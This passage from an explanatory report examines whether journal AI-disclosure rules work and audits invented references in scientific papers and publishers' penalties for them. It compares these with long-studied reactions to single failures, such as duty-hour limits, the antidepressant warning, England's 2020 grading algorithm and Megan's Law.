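Here *h* is the share of human abstracts that contain the word, *a* is the share of AI abstracts that do, and α is the proportion of AI writing in the group. If a word appears in 1 per cent of human abstracts, 11 per cent of AI abstracts and 3 per cent of the group, α is 20 per cent. He and Bu used all the adjectives together and chose the α that made the observed frequencies most likely. The method avoids many of the problems of using a detector to judge one student's essay, because nobody has to decide which abstracts AI wrote.

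AI writing rose steeply from 2023, and its monthly growth rate did not differ significantly between journals with and without a policy. Three other ways of estimating AI writing gave similar trends, although two of them also rely on word frequencies.

Whether authors disclose their AI use is a fairer test of the policies than that result. Among journals that require disclosure, 96.8 per cent allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so their rules were never meant to reduce its use.

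Very few papers disclosed AI help with writing. In a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that did, about one in a thousand. The share rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but by then roughly forty times as many papers showed statistical signs of AI. Some authors may have told the editor in a cover letter or a submission form, which this search would have missed.

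Two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy. Since about 70 per cent of journals had one, authors apparently disclosed AI use about as rarely in those journals as in the rest. The comparison is rough, because 76 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference and journals publish different numbers of papers.

### What the comparison leaves open

He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so they counted a journal that wrote its first rule in December 2024 as having a policy, even though most of its papers in the data came out earlier. That would hide the effect of a rule that worked. Nearly 800 more journals required disclosure by October 2025, most of them from the group without a policy, and some may have switched during the period the data cover.

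The study also treats every policy alike, whether it's one vague sentence or a required form, and 27 journals are too few to show what a ban does. Word frequencies also can't distinguish a researcher who had AI correct the grammar, which most journals allow, from one who had it write the paper. Even a rule that stopped all ghostwriting might barely change word frequencies if more authors used AI for polishing.

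Researchers could fix the first problem by using the Internet Archive's saved web pages to date many journals' AI policies. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) used these pages to trace how four computing societies changed their AI policies. Researchers could then run a difference-in-differences study with staggered starting dates, like the one needed for courts' standing orders.

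Disclosure rates can be far higher than one in a thousand. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI statements in 40 per cent of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, and in 64 per cent of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a conference on machine learning. Both conferences had established disclosure policies. But computer scientists are also relatively open about using AI, and these papers are newer than He and Bu's, so the policies alone don't explain the higher rates.

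The disclosure statements were often not very useful. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who consistently expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98 per cent of the EMNLP statements and 77 per cent of the ICLR ones included no declaration of responsibility. Authors mostly reported using AI to polish text and edit code, while the researchers surveyed cared more about its use to propose hypotheses or generate data.

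### Invented references

A disclosure rule might still help if it made authors check AI output. References are a convenient place to look for unchecked output, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, used a language model to clean up badly parsed titles and remove items such as news stories, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Because some genuine references always fail such a search, they measured how many failed before ChatGPT and counted only the later excess as invented. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

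| Collection | Contents | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Papers from 2025 contain an estimated 146,932 invented references, assuming the trend continued after August. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Most affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, so a handful of fraudsters can't explain the total.

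The estimate is probably too low. It misses references that combine a real title with the wrong authors, such as one that *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found in the computing education literature. An invented paper that several authors have cited may also pass as real, because those citations show up in Google Scholar.

Moderators and journals caught few of the invented references. ArXiv's moderators rejected papers containing them disproportionately often, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented references still got through. This isn't surprising, since moderators screen for obviously unsuitable papers and don't routinely check references.

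The figure for journals is more worrying. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and estimated that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained. The comparison covered only papers that a journal had accepted, so it would miss any that reviewers rejected because of false references.

A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Fortune (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Lin (2026) reports in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers.

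Both audits show that the problem is growing, but they differ on its size. Topaz's team found just over 4,000 invented references in three years of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for a single month. Topaz's team had to identify individual references as fabricated, which favours a cautious count, whereas the other estimate includes any rise in the share of unmatched references, whatever the cause.

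Neither audit compares journals with and without a disclosure rule. Invented references multiplied while such rules were spreading, so the rules weren't enough to prevent the increase, but it might have been larger without them.

### Why authors don't disclose

Some authors can't tell what the rules cover. Of the four computing societies that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined, two ask authors to disclose any AI use but give little further guidance, and none specifies which details to give. Other authors think they have nothing worth reporting. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, cited in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), more than 90 per cent considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. Authors who think of a chatbot as a better spellchecker may not see why they should disclose using it.

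Authors also have reason to fear that disclosing AI use will damage their reputations. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which He and Bu cite on this point, reports thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who did not. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. An author who cares only about reputation therefore has reason to disclose if exposure is likely and to keep quiet if it isn't. Exposure is unlikely when AI has only polished a paper, because detectors often miss such text.

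The evidence from research papers is less discouraging. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated abstracts with different disclosures. Readers rated abstracts written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust, but found human abstracts edited by AI the clearest. Disclosure also increased trust by ending speculation about who had written the text. Perhaps readers object less to AI itself than to not knowing how much the author did.

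*When disclosure rules are not enough* similarly argues that merely disclosing AI use invites readers to think less of the work before they can judge how the author checked it. Describing the checks would be more useful to readers and probably less embarrassing for the author.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory, recommended or optional for each task, depending on how necessary researchers think it is. That would shorten many statements, but their respondents put finding literature and formatting references among the tasks that least need disclosure, and those are obvious ways for invented references to get into a paper.

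In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary whose authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn database numbers into formatted references. They hadn't checked the results, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which broke the journal's rules.

### Penalties for unchecked work

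In 2026 some publishers began to punish unchecked AI errors rather than the failure to disclose AI use. In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover comments from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only if they have first been accepted elsewhere, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

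The Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* went further in October. It will retract a published paper with forged references, refuse work from all its authors for three to five years or permanently, and if necessary inform their employers and funders, according to the Chinese site ScienceNet (2026). Its definition of forgery includes citing a real paper for something it doesn't say and padding the reference list with papers the authors never read, though the latter would be very hard to prove.

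*The Lancet*'s journals reject manuscripts that contain invented references, even manuscripts they initially accepted. But Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor, told National Business Daily (2026) that current tools can't always detect invented references that look real.

These penalties are easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, because an editor can show that a cited paper doesn't exist but can rarely prove that a chatbot polished a sentence. Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

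A rough calculation supports them. ArXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026. At about 30 references each, as in Zhao and colleagues' sample, that is 1.2 million references a month. In their audit, about 1.5 per cent of references were still unmatched before the Google Scholar search. At that rate, arXiv would have about 18,000 references to investigate each month. Most would be genuine, and arXiv can impose the ban only when it is certain that one is not. Checking a random sample of papers would take less work and might deter authors almost as well, if they knew about it.

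Even careful researchers can miss an invented reference. Topaz told Lin that he started his audit after a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary it was polishing for him. He had checked the references himself, but a journal editor found the fake. A similar mistake in an arXiv paper could now get an author banned from arXiv for a year. The ban will also mostly affect newcomers and small teams, because their papers contain the most invented references.

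Automatic checks before publication would help such authors more than a ban. *Science*'s journals already run them, and a spokesperson said the journals had not yet found an invented reference in a published paper, according to ifeng. Authors can also check their own reference lists with CiteAudit, a free tool that handles up to 500 citations a day, according to The Decoder.

### Early results

No count of the authors arXiv has banned appears to be public, and nobody has yet published a comparison of invented references before and after May 2026. The only early figures concern a different countermeasure, arXiv's limit of two new papers a month per submitter, which took effect on 1 October as a stopgap after submissions had doubled in two years. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the limit should give arXiv time to improve its moderation.

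ArXiv nevertheless received about 42,000 papers that month, more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't prove that the cap failed, because submissions vary by season. The increase should be compared with the change from September to October in earlier years. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so a group might get around it by having its members take turns submitting.

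If invented references become rarer, better models will be a strong alternative explanation to the ban. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55 per cent of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other recent models still did. The *Lancet* audit found its highest rate of invented references in early 2026, but authors had probably written many of those papers months earlier with older models.

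To separate the effect of arXiv's ban from that of better models, researchers could repeat Zhao and colleagues' method and compare the change in invented references at arXiv after May 2026 with the change at preprint servers that have no such ban. Better models should reduce invented references everywhere, whereas the ban should mainly affect arXiv. Researchers should also read a sample of the real papers cited, because an author who fears a ban can use a checker to remove nonexistent references but still cite real papers for claims that aren't in them.

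## What do longer-studied reactions to single failures show?

ArXiv's ban is seven months old, and most other reactions to AI failures are less than four years old. Researchers have had longer to study how hospitals, schools and lawmakers reacted to earlier failures. Limits on junior doctors' hours and Megan's Law each followed a young person's death, and England abandoned its exam-grading algorithm days after its first results. An American warning about antidepressants for young people followed a publicised review of drug trials rather than a single death.

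### Limits on junior doctors' hours

Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, died in a New York hospital in 1984, a few hours after arriving with a fever. The junior doctors who treated her were working very long shifts, and her father, a journalist, campaigned against the practice. New York became the first state to limit doctors' hours across all specialties, according to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the published plan for a later trial. In 2003 the body that oversees American doctors' training set a national limit of 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and limited shifts to 24 hours plus a few hours to hand over patients. In 2011 it cut the longest shift for first-year doctors to 16 hours.

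Tired people do worse on tests. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites a review of 60 studies in which up to 30 hours without sleep lowered performance by 1.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average performer to about the bottom 7 per cent. But it warns that slow reactions in a laboratory are not the same as harm to patients.

Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts. In the 25 studies whose data on deaths they could pool, shorter shifts were associated with about 11 per cent lower odds of a patient dying within 30 days. But the results varied enormously, and for non-surgical patients the difference disappeared when they excluded studies that ran for more than five years. Over a long period, such as 2000 to 2010, a simple comparison of deaths mixes the effect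 of shorter shifts with the effects of other improvements in medicine.

Two large American trials avoided this problem by randomly assigning whole training programmes either to keep the 2011 shift limits or to let doctors work longer. In FIRST, which covered 117 surgical programmes, 9.0 per cent of patients died or had a serious complication under the limits, compared with 9.1 per cent under longer shifts. In iCOMPARE, which covered 63 internal medicine programmes, 12.2 per cent of patients died within 30 days under the limits, compared with 12.5 per cent under longer shifts. After adjusting for each group's death rate the year before, iCOMPARE could rule out longer shifts causing about one or more extra deaths per 100 patients, but not a smaller increase. Daitch and colleagues pooled the randomised evidence and also found no significant effect on deaths (risk ratio 1.02, 95 per cent confidence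 interval 1.00 to 1.05).

One possible reason is that shorter shifts mean more handovers, and information can get lost at each one. In a smaller trial in the review, schedules that met the 2011 limits led to more handovers and lower perceived quality of care. The limits may therefore have replaced some of the harm caused by tired doctors with harm caused by doctors who didn't know their patients. Another possibility is that the limits didn't leave doctors much better rested. One trial found no difference in chronic sleep loss or alertness between doctors on shorter and longer shifts.

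Some of the evidence favours shorter shifts. Two randomised trials in intensive care found fewer serious medical errors with them. Doctors also seem to have benefited. After the 2011 limits, car crashes among first-year doctors fell by 24 per cent and injuries from needles and other sharp objects by more than 40 per cent, though those figures come from a study without random assignment.

The 16-hour limit ended in 2017, but the 80-hour week remains. Both groups in FIRST and iCOMPARE kept the 80-hour week, so these trials can't show whether patients are safer under it than they were under the much longer hours of 1984. The first results from FIRST came out in 2016, 32 years after Zion's death.

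### The warning on antidepressants

By 2003 regulators had noticed worrying signs in antidepressant trials in young people, and many of the trials were unpublished. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how the FDA had experts at Columbia University reclassify the side effects reported in those trials without knowing who had taken the drug. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about 1.7 to 2 times as common among patients who had taken it, depending on the analysis. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the label of every antidepressant so that doctors would watch young patients more closely.

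Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, studied about 7.5 million people in 11 American health plans. They used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a measure with a projection of the earlier trend. To estimate suicide attempts, they counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning with psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers. The table gives the changes in the second year after the warnings.

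| Group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 10–17 | Down 35% | Up 2% (not significant) |
| Boys aged 10–17 | Down 26% | Up 104% |
| Women aged 18–29 | Down 25% | Up 36% |
| Men aged 18–29 | Down 21% | Up 34% |
| Adults aged 30–64 | Down 14% | Up 5% (not significant) |

In absolute terms, this was about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

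Critics mainly object to using poisonings to measure suicide attempts. Even the validation study that Lu and colleagues cite found that poisonings capture only 38 per cent of attempts and that about one poisoning in five is not an attempt. Two of the researchers behind that study later rejected this use of the measure, according to Spielmans and colleagues. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson suggested in Psychiatric News' *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014) that the increase in poisonings could reflect drug misuse instead.

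The results for teenagers are also odd. Poisonings doubled among boys and hardly changed among girls. If lost treatment were the cause, one would expect the largest increase among girls, because their antidepressant use fell most. The figures for young adults fit this explanation better.

A later review led by Stephen Soumerai, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), found 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored young patients more closely, and it found no sign that they did. Doctor visits for depression fell by 20 to 40 per cent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 per cent, according to The Hospitalist. The review also reports marked increases in poisonings and suicides. Soumerai was also the senior author of the earlier study, so the review isn't fully independent of it.

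*In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) replies that the timing is wrong. All three used to work at the FDA, and two of them contributed research to its original decision. They point out that from 2004 to 2007, while fewer young people were getting antidepressants, suicide rates fell by 46 per cent among girls aged 10 to 14 and by 30 per cent among those aged 15 to 19. Girls' rates began to rise steeply only around 2013, after prescribing had recovered.

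That argument also has a weakness, because suicides among girls were exceptionally high in 2004. Measured from 2003, the falls in Stone and colleagues' figures are only about 5 and 8 per cent. Most of the apparent improvement was a return to normal, as in Connecticut after 1955. Still, the warning's critics would predict an increase, which these figures don't show.

It is also unclear how much the warning itself reduced treatment. News stories and lawsuits came before it, several popular antidepressants lost their patents, and drug companies cut their spending on promotion by about 35 per cent between 2004 and 2006. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that antidepressant use in the Netherlands and Britain also dipped when the media covered such warnings, but only temporarily.

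The warning and its publicity together probably reduced treatment for several years. Whether that caused deaths is still disputed 22 years later, and there is no good evidence that the warning led to the closer monitoring it was meant to bring. Regulators still use such warnings, however. In October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning for the leaflets that patients get with antidepressants. It stressed that it did not want to discourage people from taking the drugs.

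### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its exams, including A-levels, which most university applicants need. Teachers instead estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, worried that teachers would be too generous, so it designed an algorithm to standardise the grades. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* explains that the algorithm used the teachers' rankings, the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment.

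In simplified form, the share of a school's students who would get a particular grade in a subject was

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The algorithm used earlier exam results to predict what share of this year's students (*q*) and of the students from those recent years (*p*) would get it. *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were available. Both predictions used national patterns. Readers of FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) were still trying to work out this detail from the technical documents.

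Suppose 10 per cent of a school's chemistry students usually got an A. If the predictions were 14 per cent for this year's group and 12 per cent for earlier groups, and all the earlier results were available, 12 per cent of this year's students would get an A. In a class of 25, the three students the teacher had ranked highest would get one. If nobody at the school had recently got the top grade, and this year's group was no stronger than usual, even a brilliant student could not get it.

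Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so teachers' grades counted for more in those classes. This helped private schools, which have more small classes. Their share of top grades rose more than twice as much as that of ordinary state schools.

Students got their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, and many students lost university places that depended on their grades. FE News' *Ofqual Guide to GCSE results 2020* (2020) reports that after protests, Ofqual's chair announced on 17 August that students would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

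The reversal reduced the harm to students whom the algorithm had marked down, but caused the grade inflation the algorithm was supposed to prevent. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent. According to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*, teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than earlier results across A-levels and GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16.

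*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) examined for Ofqual whether teachers had favoured some groups. It compared the 2020 grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019, taking account of students' backgrounds and earlier attainment. Most gaps between types of school and student were about the same as before, so teachers were generous to nearly everyone.

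Grades decide who gets a university place, and far more students now met the conditions of their offers. The government lifted its limit on student numbers, but popular courses still had limited places, and some students had to wait a year. The higher grades also put people with grades from other years at a disadvantage when they competed with the class of 2020. A-level grades in England returned to roughly their 2019 level only in 2023.

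Nobody can establish whether the algorithm's grades or the teachers' were more accurate, because the students never took the exams. Ofqual found it plausible that the optimistic predictions teachers had already made for university applications influenced some of the grades they gave, according to Research Professional News' *Some 2020 A-level grades could have been influenced by predicted grades*. That would help explain why the average was too high, but it wouldn't identify which students got the wrong grade. Ofqual was also evaluating the consequences of its own failure, although it did so quickly, publishing its first three evaluations that December.

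### Megan's Law

In July 1994 a neighbour with convictions for sex offences murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. Her parents had not known about his record. Within months, New Jersey passed a law to warn residents about convicted sex offenders living nearby, and in 1996 Congress required every state to have one. Many states already required offenders to register their addresses with the police, or soon would because of a federal law named after a boy in Minnesota.

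Informing the police about sex offenders and informing the neighbours are different measures, but earlier studies had often treated them as one. *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (Prescott and Rockoff, 2011) separated them with monthly police data from 15 states, whose laws took effect at different times. It also used the number of people on each register. Informing the public can't affect registered offenders when the register is empty, but it can deter people who fear being listed. If the effect changes as the register grows, this is probably because of how those already on it behave.

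The states recorded about 9.2 sex offences per 10,000 people a year. Registration with the police reduced this by 1.21, or 13 per cent, in a state with a register of average size, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. The decrease was mainly in offences against acquaintances and neighbours. Offences by strangers did not rise, so there was no sign that offenders had switched to victims who didn't know them.

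Telling the public had two opposite effects. If *R* is the number of registered offenders per 10,000 people, the estimated change in yearly offences per 10,000 people was

change = −1.17 + 0.082*R*

Public notification reduced offences by about 13 per cent when the register was empty, presumably through deterrence. The reduction shrank as the register grew and disappeared at about 14 registered offenders per 10,000 people. At the average register size of 16 per 10,000, the estimated effect was a slight increase in offences, too small to distinguish from zero. Prescott and Rockoff suggest that publicly exposed offenders lose their jobs, homes and friends, and so have less to lose by offending again. If so, notification deterred only people who were not on the register and made those on it more likely to reoffend.

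The data cover only reported offences, and victims report fewer than half of rapes and sexual assaults. A law can change that share, for example if victims don't report a relative because they don't want the relative's name published. When the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimated deterrent effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, but the harmful effect of larger registers under notification remained. A later federal review, *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies* (Flattery and Noel, 2020), called the research as a whole indeterminate.

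Prescott and Rockoff argue that these laws were easier to study because states passed them in reaction to one or two gruesome crimes, often in another state, at a time when sex offences were generally falling. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, was reacting to an exceptionally bad year in his own state. Many American judges who issued standing orders on AI were reacting to a case in New York rather than to a wave of invented citations in their own courts, so regression to the mean should be less of a problem in evaluating their orders.

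### How far the lessons apply to AI

| Reaction | Evidence of benefit | Little or no effect found | Where harm may have moved | From event to key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter shifts for doctors | Fewer accidents among doctors | Patients' deaths | From tiredness to handovers | 32 years |
| Antidepressant warning | None for the intended monitoring | Suicides, in one large study | From side effects to untreated depression | 10 years, still disputed |
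| Return to teachers' grades | Reversed the algorithm's downgrades | Most gaps between groups | To students in other years | 4 months |
| Registering offenders with police | Probably fewer offences | Offences by strangers | No sign of displacement | 17 years |
| Telling the public about offenders | Some deterrence | Total offences, with an average register | To reoffending by people on the list | 17 years |

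These cases can't show how often reactive measures work, because researchers tend to study the controversial ones. But they show that a measure can affect people other than its target. Limits on doctors' hours seem to have protected doctors more clearly than patients, and Megan's Law may have deterred people who weren't on the register. A court that evaluates an AI certificate should therefore look separately at lawyers who already check their citations, lawyers who don't, and people without a lawyer.

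The older cases also had baseline data, which AI rules mostly lack. Hospitals record deaths whatever their shift rules are, and police forces were recording sex offences before Megan's Law. Courts have no similar count of invented citations from before their standing orders, and universities don't know how many students cheated before they bought detectors.

The biggest difference is how quickly AI changes. A night without sleep affects a doctor in 2026 much as it did in 1984, but ChatGPT often invented citations in 2023 and some leading models now rarely do. A study that takes 17 years, or even three, may give a sound answer about a tool nobody uses any more.

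A comparison group can separate a rule's effect from that of better models, but the rule also prevents fewer errors as models improve. Suppose 5 per cent of AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case, and a rule requiring a certificate halves that share. The rule prevents one bad brief for every 40 AI-assisted briefs. If better models cut the error rate to 0.5 per cent and the rule still halves it, the rule prevents one for every 400, with the same amount of paperwork for lawyers.

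On the other hand, some AI failures show up much sooner than the harms in the older cases did. Software can find an invented citation as soon as a lawyer files the brief, so a court could get useful evidence on whether its countermeasure works within a year, and repeat the test when the models change. A school moratorium or an age limit on companion chatbots can't be tested that quickly, because the main effects on learning or mental health may take years to appear. By then, the pupils and teenagers affected will probably be using quite different AI.
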